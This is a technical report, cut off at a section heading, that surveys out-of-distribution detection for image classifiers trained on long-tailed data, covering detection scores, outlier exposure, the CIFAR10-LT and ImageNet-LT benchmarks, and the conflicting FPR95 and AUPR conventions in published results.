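# Robustness of deep classifiers to class imbalance and out-of-distribution inputs: why they fail together and how training can help

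## Background: unequal class frequencies, unfamiliar inputs and detection scores

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Suppose the examples are 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 50 of trucks, and the next picture shows a bicycle. The classifier has no output for "neither", so it will label the bicycle an airplane or a truck, and it may give that label as high a probability as it would for a real airplane. An operator can add a rule that rejects any picture whose label has a low probability. But with only 50 trucks to learn from, the classifier may give real trucks low probabilities, so the rule can reject trucks and still accept the bicycle.

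Class imbalance and out-of-distribution inputs have separate literatures. Work on long-tailed recognition deals with training sets in which a few classes hold most of the examples, while work on out-of-distribution detection deals with inputs unlike the training data. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) credits *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) with the first formal treatment of the two together. In this report, a known class is one that the classifier learned to recognise, an in-distribution input belongs to a known class, and an outlier is an input that belongs to none.

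### From features to probabilities

A deep classifier first passes the pixels of an input $x$ through many layers, which turn them into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h(x)$. The space of all such vectors is the feature space. A final layer then computes a raw score for each class $c$, called a logit:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

The weights $w_c$ and the bias $b_c$ come from training. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

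$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the bicycle gets a logit of 4 for airplane and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 57.3, so the probabilities are 0.953 for airplane and 0.047 for truck.

The sum in the denominator includes only the known classes, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) objected that this constraint makes no sense where unknown classes will appear. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) explicitly writes softmax as the probability of a class given that the input belongs to a known class. On that reading, 0.953 is the probability that the picture shows an airplane, given that it shows an airplane or a truck. If the picture shows a bicycle, that condition is false, but this can't be seen from the number.

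Softmax tends not to spread its probabilities evenly when the input is unfamiliar. It exponentiates the logits, so each extra unit of difference between two logits multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a modest gap is enough for near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

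### Unequal class frequencies

The imbalance ratio, usually written $\rho$, is the number of training examples of the most frequent class divided by that of the least frequent. For the airplanes and trucks, it is 5,000/50 = 100. Classes with many examples are called head classes, and those with few are called tail classes. The cutoff between them is a matter of choice.

Most experiments on the subject use datasets that researchers have made unequal on purpose. The standard one with the fewest classes is CIFAR10-LT, a cut-down version of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, spread evenly over ten classes. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, introduced the procedure: put the classes in order and remove training images so that the class sizes decay exponentially. With $K$ classes, and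 $n_k$ images in the $k$-th, the rule is

$$n_k = n_1\,\mu^{\,k-1}, \qquad \mu = \rho^{-1/(K-1)}$$

For ten classes and a ratio of 100, $\mu$ is $100^{-1/9}$, or about 0.6, so each class keeps roughly 60% as many images as the one before it. The classes are in alphabetical order, so airplanes come first and trucks last. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* lists the counts below.

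| Class | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 40.3% |
| Automobile | 2,997 | 24.2% |
| Bird | 1,796 | 14.5% |
| Cat | 1,077 | 8.7% |
| Deer | 645 | 5.2% |
| Dog | 387 | 3.1% |
| Frog | 232 | 1.9% |
| Horse | 139 | 1.1% |
| Ship | 83 | 0.7% |
| Truck | 50 | 0.4% |

Only 12,406 of the 50,000 training images remain, and 79% of them are airplanes, automobiles and birds. The test set still has 1,000 images of every class. A classifier that never predicts "truck" could therefore make almost no errors on the training data but would misclassify at least a tenth of the test images.

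CIFAR100-LT applies the same rule to a hundred classes, from 500 images down to 5, a ratio of 100. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with between 1,280 and 5 images each, a ratio of 256. Besides exponential decay, *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) tests step imbalance, in which classes come in two sizes. Datasets that nobody has thinned out can be even more imbalanced. Cui and colleagues give ratios of 435 and 500 for the 2017 and 2018 editions of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with thousands of species.

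Small classes also appear rarely during training, because networks learn from small random batches of images. In *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Yuan (2026) calculated that a CIFAR100-LT class with five images is missing from about 94% of batches of 128. Yuan also found that sampling every class equally often, a common remedy, lowered accuracy even on the tail classes at an imbalance ratio of 100, probably because the network then overfits the same few images. Another common remedy, logit adjustment, keeps the batches unchanged and corrects the logits by the logarithm of class frequency.

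### New classes and new conditions

Semantic shift means that an input belongs to a class absent from the training data, as the bicycle does. An input can also appear under new conditions even if its class is known, like a truck at night when all the training pictures show daylight. This is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so a bicycle at night is shifted along both.

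"Out-of-distribution" mainly means that an input belongs to a new class, and "outlier" below refers to the bicycle, not the truck at night. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Users generally want the classifier to recognize the truck at night because truck is one of its classes, but any label it gave the bicycle would be wrong, so rejection is the only good outcome. The survey allows exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, a hospital may want predictions only on scans that closely match the training data, so a change of conditions is enough reason to reject a scan.

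Class proportions can also change while the inputs within each class look the same as before, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes as label shift. CIFAR10-LT has such a shift built in, since trucks make up 0.4% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Although trucks are rare in training, they are still a known class and therefore not outliers.

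Researchers usually take test outliers from another dataset, such as the photographed house numbers of SVHN or a collection of textures. That dataset may also contain pictures of known classes, so Wang and colleagues used a benchmark that sorts test images by what they show rather than by the dataset they come from.

### Three detection scores

A detector rejects outliers by giving each input a number, called the detection score, and comparing it with a threshold. Many detection scores exist, and three recur in the literature on class imbalance.

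The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c$$

A low score counts as a sign of an outlier. For the bicycle with logits 4 and 1, the score is 0.953. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed that outliers tend to get lower scores than correctly classified inputs, even where both scores are high. They did not claim that a score is a trustworthy probability of being right.

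Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits directly, the energy:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{z_c/T}$$

$T$ is a constant called the temperature. At $T = 1$, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator, so for the bicycle it is −log 57.3, or −4.05. The direction is reversed, so a higher energy suggests an outlier.

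To see what separates the two scores, subtract 3 from both logits, which gives 1 and −2. The gap between them is the same, so the probabilities are too, and the maximum softmax probability stays at 0.953. The energy rises from −4.05 to −1.05. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits and energy retains it. Liu and colleagues express the relation as an identity (for $T = 1$):

$$\log \max_c p_c = E(x) + \max_c z_c$$

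In the example, −4.05 + 4 = −0.05, which is the logarithm of 0.953. Inputs from known classes tend to have a low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference that a detector needs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had nearly the same maximum softmax probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

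The Mahalanobis distance skips the logits and works in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class's training images, and a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means. The score is

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

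The expression after the minus sign is a squared distance from the input to the class mean. The inverse covariance rescales it so that a deviation counts for less in directions where features vary a lot. The maximum picks the nearest class. A score near zero means the input lies close to some class mean, and a very negative score suggests an outlier. All classes share one $\hat\Sigma$, and every training image counts equally towards it. On CIFAR10-LT, the three largest classes would therefore supply 79% of the images used to estimate $\hat\Sigma$, while the mean for trucks would be estimated from 50 images.

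### Comparing scores: AUROC

Researchers compare detection scores mostly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers detected against the share of known-class inputs wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a random known-class input. For example, if three known-class images have energies −11, −8 and −5, and two outliers have energies −7 and −4, the outlier has the higher energy in five of the six pairs of an outlier and a known-class image. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%. A perfect score has an AUROC of 100%, and one that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

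AUROC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but the better detection score can depend on the threshold an operator means to use, and AUROC can hide this. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against six sets of outliers, and energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% with the maximum softmax probability to 91.9%. On the house numbers, energy was slightly worse, at 91.0% against 91.9%, despite its advantage on the pair of images above. Yet with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, energy accepted 36% of the house numbers and the maximum softmax probability accepted 48%.

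Lee and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as outliers. The plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. It rose to 99.1% once they added a small perturbation to each input and combined the scores of several layers. All these figures come from training sets with classes of equal size. When class sizes differ, it also matters which known-class inputs a detector wrongly rejects, and a single AUROC does not show that.

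### Outlier exposure

Any of the three scores can be added to a finished classifier. The alternative is to change the training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed the network auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled images from outside the known classes that stand in for the unknown outliers of the future. For their CIFAR classifiers they took these from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web, after removing the ones that also appear in CIFAR. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

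$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled training images $D_{\text{in}}$, where $y$ is the correct class of image $x$. Cross-entropy is zero when the network gives the correct class probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls. For example, an image of a truck has a loss of 3.05 if the network gives "truck" a probability of only 0.047.

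The second average runs over the auxiliary outliers $D_{\text{aux}}$. They have no correct class, so the term weights the probabilities of all $K$ known classes equally. It is smallest when every class gets a probability of exactly $1/K$. If the bicycle were an auxiliary outlier, its probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047 would give a value of 1.55, while an even split would give 0.69, the minimum for two classes. Training thus pushes the output on such images towards equal probabilities, which lowers their maximum softmax probability. Wang and colleagues and Udayangani and colleagues write this term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This gives different values, but the minimum is still at equal probabilities.

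The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count relative to the labelled images. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, chosen so that classification accuracy hardly changed. They kept equal probabilities as the target for outliers because these worked well enough on their datasets, but noted that with unequal classes, training could instead push the output on outliers towards the class frequencies. In CIFAR10-LT, that would mean 40.3% for airplane and 0.4% for truck.

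## The two errors and how they are measured

A detector that compares a score with a threshold can flag an input from a known class as an outlier (a false rejection), or accept an outlier and give it the label of a known class (a false acceptance). When class sizes differ, false rejections mainly affect tail classes, and accepted outliers mostly get the labels of head classes.

Suppose an operator tries a detector on 1,000 airplanes, 1,000 trucks and 1,000 outliers. The detector accepts an image if its maximum softmax probability reaches the threshold. With invented numbers, two thresholds might give these results:

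| Threshold | Airplanes rejected | Trucks rejected | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 600 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts most of the trucks but also half of the outliers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes it reject nearly all the outliers, but also most of the trucks. Raising the threshold never adds a false acceptance and never removes a false rejection, so the operator can only trade one error for the other. Because the scores of trucks and outliers overlap, and moving the threshold doesn't change them, reducing both errors at once requires a different score or a different classifier.

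Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, measured this overlap. They trained a classifier on CIFAR10-LT with outlier exposure, then compared the outliers separately with head-class and tail-class test images. A threshold that accepted 95% of the head-class images also accepted 21% of the outliers. Accepting 95% of the tail-class images required a lower threshold, which accepted 72% of the outliers.

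### Balanced against long-tailed training

Wang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how much class imbalance harms outlier detection. They trained each of six existing methods twice, once on the balanced CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. They used ResNet18, a small standard image classifier, throughout and averaged the results over six sets of test outliers.

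Plain softmax uses ordinary training and takes the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The other five methods also train on auxiliary outliers. EnergyOE raises the energy of these outliers instead of training the classifier to give them equal class probabilities. OECC replaces the outlier term of outlier exposure with a different loss and adds a term that calibrates confidence. NTOM adds an outlier class to the classifier and picks the hardest auxiliary outliers for each round of training. SOFL uses several outlier classes.

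| Method | AUROC, balanced (%) | AUROC, long-tailed (%) | Accuracy, balanced (%) | Accuracy, long-tailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 85.86 | 72.28 | 93.45 | 72.34 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68 | 89.92 | 92.81 | 73.30 |
| EnergyOE | 96.59 | 89.31 | 93.07 | 74.68 |
| SOFL | 96.74 | 91.13 | 89.13 | 54.42 |
| OECC | 96.27 | 87.28 | 91.95 | 60.16 |
| NTOM | 96.92 | 92.89 | 91.44 | 66.41 |

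Every method has a lower AUROC on CIFAR10-LT than on balanced data. The drop is 13.6 points for plain softmax and 6.8 points for outlier exposure. The five methods with auxiliary outliers lie within 0.7 points of each other on balanced data but spread over 5.6 points on CIFAR10-LT, so balanced results are little indication of which method will perform well under imbalance. Accuracy also matters, because NTOM has the best AUROC on CIFAR10-LT but its accuracy is 7 points below that of outlier exposure, and SOFL misclassifies almost half of the test images.

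CIFAR10-LT is imbalanced, but it also has only a quarter as many training images as CIFAR-10, so some of the loss could come from having less data overall. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this is not the main cause. At an imbalance ratio of 50 instead of 100, the AUROC of outlier exposure was 93.13%, which recovers about half of the loss. By the formula for class sizes, the training set grows only from 12,406 images to about 14,000, while the smallest class doubles from 50 images to 100. A balanced training set of 12,406 images would have been a cleaner control.

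Standard remedies for class imbalance did not help detection either. Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three of them: giving rare classes more weight in the loss, rescaling the weights of the final layer, and logit adjustment. On CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC was between 89.3% and 89.6%, slightly below the 89.9% for outlier exposure alone. On CIFAR100-LT, logit adjustment raised classification accuracy from 39.3% to 42.1%, but the AUROC stayed at 72.6%.

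### Which classes the errors fall on

An AUROC over all known classes is an average, so it can differ greatly from the AUROC for head or tail classes alone. The table gives Miao and colleagues' separate AUROCs for telling outliers from tail-class images and from head-class images. COCL, their own method, trains an outlier class and corrects the logits for class frequency.

| Training set | Method | Tail classes against outliers (%) | Head classes against outliers (%) |
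|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure | 82.60 | 95.97 |
| CIFAR10-LT | COCL | 91.91 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier exposure | 64.08 | 84.42 |
| CIFAR100-LT | COCL | 74.85 | 87.73 |

With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, accuracy on the head classes is 95.97%, close to the 96.68% that Wang and colleagues got from balanced training. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy is in the tail classes. COCL improves accuracy by 9.3 points on tail classes and 0.4 on head classes. On CIFAR100-LT, tail accuracy with outlier exposure is only 14 points above chance.

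This split shows which known classes look like outliers, but not which label an accepted outlier receives. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, counted both errors by class. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, then sorted the falsely rejected images by true class and the falsely accepted outliers by predicted class. They did this on CIFAR10-LT for outlier exposure, an energy-based detector and PASCL, Wang and colleagues' method for separating tail classes from outliers.

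With all three detectors, the rejected images came disproportionately from tail classes, and the accepted outliers mostly got head-class labels. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many images of every class, so the first finding is not due to tail classes having more images to reject. The threshold fixes the share of outliers accepted at 5%, so only their distribution over the classes is informative.

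Liu, Fu and colleagues also looked at the outliers that the detectors caught, and these did not lean towards head classes. With outlier exposure, the average probability of the predicted class was between 0.11 and 0.16 for every class, close to the 0.10 of an even split over ten classes. Only the outliers that the detectors missed therefore lean towards head classes.

Miao and colleagues found the same two tendencies on CIFAR100-LT in a different kind of network, which has an outlier class. The network predicted head classes for outliers with high confidence, and it gave tail-class images a higher outlier probability than head-class images. Wang and colleagues had attributed the loss of AUROC mainly to confusion between tail classes and outliers, but the later counts show that this is only one of the two errors.

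### FPR95, AUPR and ACC95

Besides AUROC, most papers report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. The threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, and FPR95 is its error rate on the other group. The name does not specify which group counts as positive.

Wang and colleagues count outliers as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, and FPR95 is the share of known-class images it wrongly rejects. Miao and colleagues count known-class images as positives, and note this difference from Wang and colleagues. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class images, and FPR95 is the share of outliers it wrongly accepts. Below, we call the first measure "FPR95 (rejection)" and the second "FPR95 (acceptance)".

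In the invented example, at a threshold of 0.9 the detector rejects 95% of the outliers but also 700 of the 2,000 airplanes and trucks, so FPR95 (rejection) is 35%. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector accepts 95% of the airplanes and trucks but also 500 of the 1,000 outliers, so FPR95 (acceptance) is 50%.

Both conventions are valid, and the choice depends on which error the operator must limit. An operator who must catch nearly all outliers needs to know how many good inputs will be rejected, while one who can reject only a few good inputs needs to know how many outliers will be accepted. Under both conventions, the rate for known-class inputs is an average over all known classes. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of the known-class images in the CIFAR-10 test set rejects 500 of them, and all 500 could be trucks, which is half of that class.

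AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, has the same ambiguity. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that belong to the positive group, and recall is the share of the positive group that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Miao and colleagues report both AP-out, which treats outliers as positives, and AP-in, which treats known-class images as positives. The AUPR that Wang and colleagues report corresponds to AP-out.

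Unlike AUROC, AUPR also depends on the sizes of the two groups, because a larger positive group makes high precision easier. For outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, Miao and colleagues got similar AUROCs with two sets of outliers, 92.3% on the textures and 90.2% on Places365, a collection of photographed scenes. But AP-out rose from 82.6% on the textures to 95.2% on the scenes, while AP-in fell from 96.0% to 82.1%. The texture set is smaller than the CIFAR-10 test set and the scene set is larger, which would produce this pattern even if the detector did equally well on both.

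ACC95 is the classification accuracy on the known-class images that the detector still accepts when it catches 95% of the outliers. It can rise when detection gets worse. Wang and colleagues explain that a detector with many false rejections discards the hard known-class images along with the outliers, which leaves the classifier with easy ones.

In their results for outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set was 73.8%. With house numbers as outliers, the detector rejected 16% of the known-class images and ACC95 was 81.3%. With outliers from CIFAR-100, which look much more like CIFAR-10 images, the detector rejected 57% of the known-class images and ACC95 rose to 94.6%.

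Multiplying ACC95 by the share of images accepted gives a lower number, the share of known-class images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. This is 68% for the house numbers and only 41% for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-LT, the calculation reverses the ranking of plain softmax and PASCL. Softmax has the higher ACC95, 92.6% against 89.6%, but it accepts and correctly labels only 9% of known-class images, compared with 11% for PASCL.

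Wang and colleagues also fix the share of known-class images that the detector rejects and report accuracy on the rest. This avoids the problem and makes the result independent of the choice of outliers. When the detector rejects 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy on the rest is 78.9% with outlier exposure and 82.0% with PASCL.

### Mixed conventions in published tables

One paper reports an FPR95 of about 35% for outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, and another reports 53%. The AUROCs are 89.77% and 89.76%, so the detectors are about equally good, and the gap in FPR95 comes from the convention used to compute it. The table compares the two papers.

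| Method | CIFAR10-LT, rejection (%) | CIFAR10-LT, acceptance (%) | CIFAR100-LT, rejection (%) | CIFAR100-LT, acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
| Plain softmax | 66.07 | 85.33 | 82.01 | 89.71 |
| Outlier exposure | 34.65 | 53.19 | 68.89 | 86.30 |
| EnergyOE | 40.88 | 33.80 | 71.78 | 76.33 |
| PASCL | 33.36 | 42.90 | 67.44 | 79.38 |

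The convention also affects how large a method's improvement appears. On CIFAR10-LT, PASCL improves on outlier exposure by 1.3 points in false rejections and by 10.3 in false acceptances. EnergyOE is worse than outlier exposure on the first measure and much better on the second. Differences in training may explain part of this reversal, since EnergyOE's AUROC is also higher in the second paper, at 91.9% against 89.3% in the first.

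Liu, Fu and colleagues put both kinds of figure in one column of their main comparison. They define FPR95 as the false positive rate on outliers when the detector accepts 95% of the known-class inputs. But their rows for plain softmax, OECC, EnergyOE, outlier exposure and PASCL repeat Wang and colleagues' figures, which are rejection rates. The rows for COCL and three other recent methods repeat Miao and colleagues' figures, which are acceptance rates. The AUPR column is mixed in the same way, with AP-out in the older rows and AP-in in the four newer ones.

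On CIFAR100-LT, the column makes COCL look almost 7 points worse than PASCL, at 74.09% against 67.44%. By COCL's own convention, PASCL's figure is 79.38%, so COCL is 5 points better. The AUPR column exaggerates COCL's advantage. It puts COCL 12 points ahead, at 79.37% against 67.18%, whereas the AP-out figures are 73.58% and 67.18%, a gap of about 6 points.

COCL and PASCL may be about equal under the rejection convention. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* reports new runs of both on CIFAR100-LT with outliers as the positive group, in which FPR95 was 67.9% for COCL and 67.7% for PASCL. These results are consistent with COCL's advantage being confined to false acceptances, but they do not prove it, because COCL's AUROC was 74.7% in these runs, compared with 78.3% in its original paper.

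Liu, Fu and colleagues noticed that COCL's published figures on ImageNet-LT disagreed with PASCL's, especially in AUPR. They reran COCL on that benchmark and got an AUROC of 73.9% and an FPR95 of 76.4%. For PASCL, Wang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both report an AUROC of 68.0%, but Wang and colleagues report an AUPR of 70.2% and Miao and colleagues an AP-out of 82.7%. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 images in each test group, so groups of unequal size in Miao and colleagues' paper would explain the difference. COCL's FPR95 remains uncertain even after the rerun, because *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* reports 86.1% on the same benchmark by the rejection convention, almost 10 points higher than in the rerun, with an AUROC less than 2 points lower.

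Newer papers are more consistent about the convention. The 2025 paper on refined separate class learning reran its competitors and uses the rejection convention and AP-out throughout. *VMF-GOS* (2026), which trains with synthetic outliers, also defines FPR95 as the share of known-class images rejected. Udayangani and colleagues report 92.56, 91.94 and 30.60 for a method called BE-OE on CIFAR10-LT. The first two figures equal the AUROC and AP-out that Miao and colleagues report for what appears to be the same method under the name BERL. The third differs from Miao and colleagues' FPR95 of 32.83, as expected if Udayangani and colleagues count false rejections.

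Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers share a convention. The AUROC of EnergyOE on ImageNet-LT is 64.8% in Wang and colleagues, 69.4% in Miao and colleagues and 75.6% in the 2025 reruns. That range is wider than the gap between most competing methods. In the 2025 reruns, the older methods EnergyOE and SOFL also detect outliers better than PASCL and COCL.

The choice of detection score matters just as much. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) tested classifiers trained by several of these methods with six scores. For COCL trained with auxiliary outliers on CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC ranged from 62.3% to 89.8% depending on the score. Without auxiliary outliers, COCL reached at most 76.4%, while PASCL reached 88.9%. A table that gives each method one score and one source of outliers therefore compares combinations of training loss,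 score and outliers, and differences in the results may not be due to the training loss.

### Test sets and auxiliary outliers

The usual test outliers for classifiers trained on CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT come from SC-OOD (semantically coherent out-of-distribution detection), the benchmark that sorts images by what they show. It draws on six sources: textures, SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), LSUN (also scenes), Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of object), and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did not supply the known classes.

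The outlier test sets vary a lot in difficulty. With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 95.1% on the house numbers and 83.4% on CIFAR-100. Detection is harder still on CIFAR100-LT, which has a hundred classes. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, PASCL reaches 62.3% there and COCL 62.1%, not far above chance.

The average therefore depends on which of the six sets it includes. *VMF-GOS* averages over five and reports the CIFAR outliers separately, as a harder test. Excluding the CIFAR outliers from Wang and colleagues' outlier exposure results on CIFAR10-LT raises the average AUROC from 89.8% to 91.1% and lowers FPR95 (rejection) from 34.7% to 30.2%, with no change to the classifier. The change in AUROC is about as large as PASCL's whole gain over outlier exposure, and the change in FPR95 is more than three times as large as PASCL's gain on that metric.

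ImageNet-LT is the large-scale benchmark. It has 115,800 training images, according to *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025), and researchers usually train the larger ResNet50 on it. Wang and colleagues built two sets of outliers to go with it, both from ImageNet-22k, a larger collection that covers many more classes:

- ImageNet-1k-OOD, for testing, has 50,000 images from 1,000 randomly chosen classes, with 50 images in each.
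- ImageNet-Extra, for training, has 517,711 images from 500 other classes.

The auxiliary and test outliers share no classes with each other or with ImageNet-LT, but they come from the same source, so the auxiliary outliers probably resemble the test outliers in style more than truly unexpected inputs would. Detection was still poor. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 66.3%, and when set to catch 95% of the outliers, the detector also rejected 88% of the known-class images.

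An outlier image can contain known objects even when the class lists are separate, because a photograph can show objects that its label doesn't cover. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested the effect of cleaning eleven outlier test sets, using classifiers trained on the balanced ImageNet. Cleaning lowered FPR95 on every set, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average and by as much as 25.1 points. This suggests that close to half of the apparent errors were problems with the test images. Detection can still be harder than the results on the cleaned sets suggest. On the paper's new benchmark, the best combination of classifier and detection score had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

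The auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR experiments come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, withdrew in 2020 after other researchers found offensive labels and pictures in it. They asked people to stop using the collection and to delete their copies. In later papers, Wang and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, and Liu, Fu and colleagues name it as their source of auxiliary outliers. The 2025 paper on refined separate class learning uses a subset of 300,000 images that has circulated separately. Anyone who avoids the collection has to rerun the older methods on other outliers before comparing with them.

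### Scoring wrong labels and outliers together

Accuracy can improve while AUROC worsens, or the reverse, as NTOM and SOFL showed, but an operator has to choose one system. The operator wants the system to accept an input only if it will label it correctly. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) proposed two measures based on this aim, in which a wrong label on a known-class input and any label on an outlier both count as errors.

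Their system uses two scores with a threshold for each. One score indicates whether the input belongs to a known class, and the other whether the predicted label is right. The system accepts an input only if it passes both thresholds. Let $N$ be the number of known-class inputs in the test, $A$ the number of inputs of any kind that the system accepts, and $C$ the number that it accepts and labels correctly. Precision is then $C/A$ and recall is $C/N$, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, simplifies to

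$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

The first measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds ("DS" stands for double scoring). The second, DS-AURC, covers the whole range of strictness. For each share $u$ of known-class inputs accepted, it takes the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk, where risk is the share of accepted inputs that are errors:

$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{\text{pairs with share } u} \left(1 - \frac{C}{A}\right) du$$

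A lower value is better. If both scores are the same, the measures reduce to their ordinary versions with one threshold.

The threshold that gives the best F1 depends on how common outliers are. In the airplane and truck example, assume for simplicity that the classifier labels every accepted airplane and truck correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts 1,900 of them and 500 outliers, so F1 is 3,800/4,400, or 86%. At 0.9, it accepts 1,300 of them and 50 outliers, and F1 falls to 78%. With 10,000 outliers instead of 1,000, F1 is 43% at 0.5 and 68% at 0.9, so the higher threshold is better. A DS-F1 from a benchmark therefore applies only to a similar mix of inputs.

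Li and colleagues tested their measures on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, a training method that pastes patches of one image into another gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training and better detection of handwritten digits as outliers. But its confidence scores separated correct from incorrect CIFAR-100 predictions less well. Both new measures ranked ordinary training higher, while the separate results did not establish an overall ranking.

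A second score helped only slightly when outliers resembled the known classes. With the maximum softmax probability alone, F1 on CIFAR-100 was 67.4% for similar outliers and 57.0% for dissimilar ones. The best second score for each case raised these to 67.7% and 59.2%. DS-F1 can never be lower than F1 with either score alone, because an operator could set the other threshold so low that everything passes it. An increase is therefore weak evidence that the second score is useful.

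That guarantee also requires the best thresholds for the test data, which an operator does not know in advance. Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and then applied them to handwritten digits. Using both scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for each score alone. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, so choosing thresholds on the wrong outliers lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while adding a second score raised it by at most 1.6.

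All these tests used training sets with balanced or nearly balanced classes. Both measures also pool all known-class inputs, so they cannot show the harm to tail classes unless they are broken down by class. For example, in a test with a hundred equally common classes, a system that rejected every image of one class would lose at most one percentage point of recall.

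## Why rare classes get low confidence and outliers get high confidence

A common explanation for both errors starts with training, which fits the frequent classes first and most closely. The weights for a rare class depend on few examples and carry noise from the frequent classes. New examples of the rare class therefore land closer to the decision boundary than its training examples did, so they get low scores and the detector rejects them. Outliers lie far from all the training data, where ordinary training does not determine the output, and the larger weights and biases of the frequent classes tend to give those classes the highest scores.

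The evidence for each step comes from a different setting, and most of the theory covers only linear classifiers. The next section gives a separate explanation, based on treating class frequencies as prior probabilities.

### Networks fit frequent classes first

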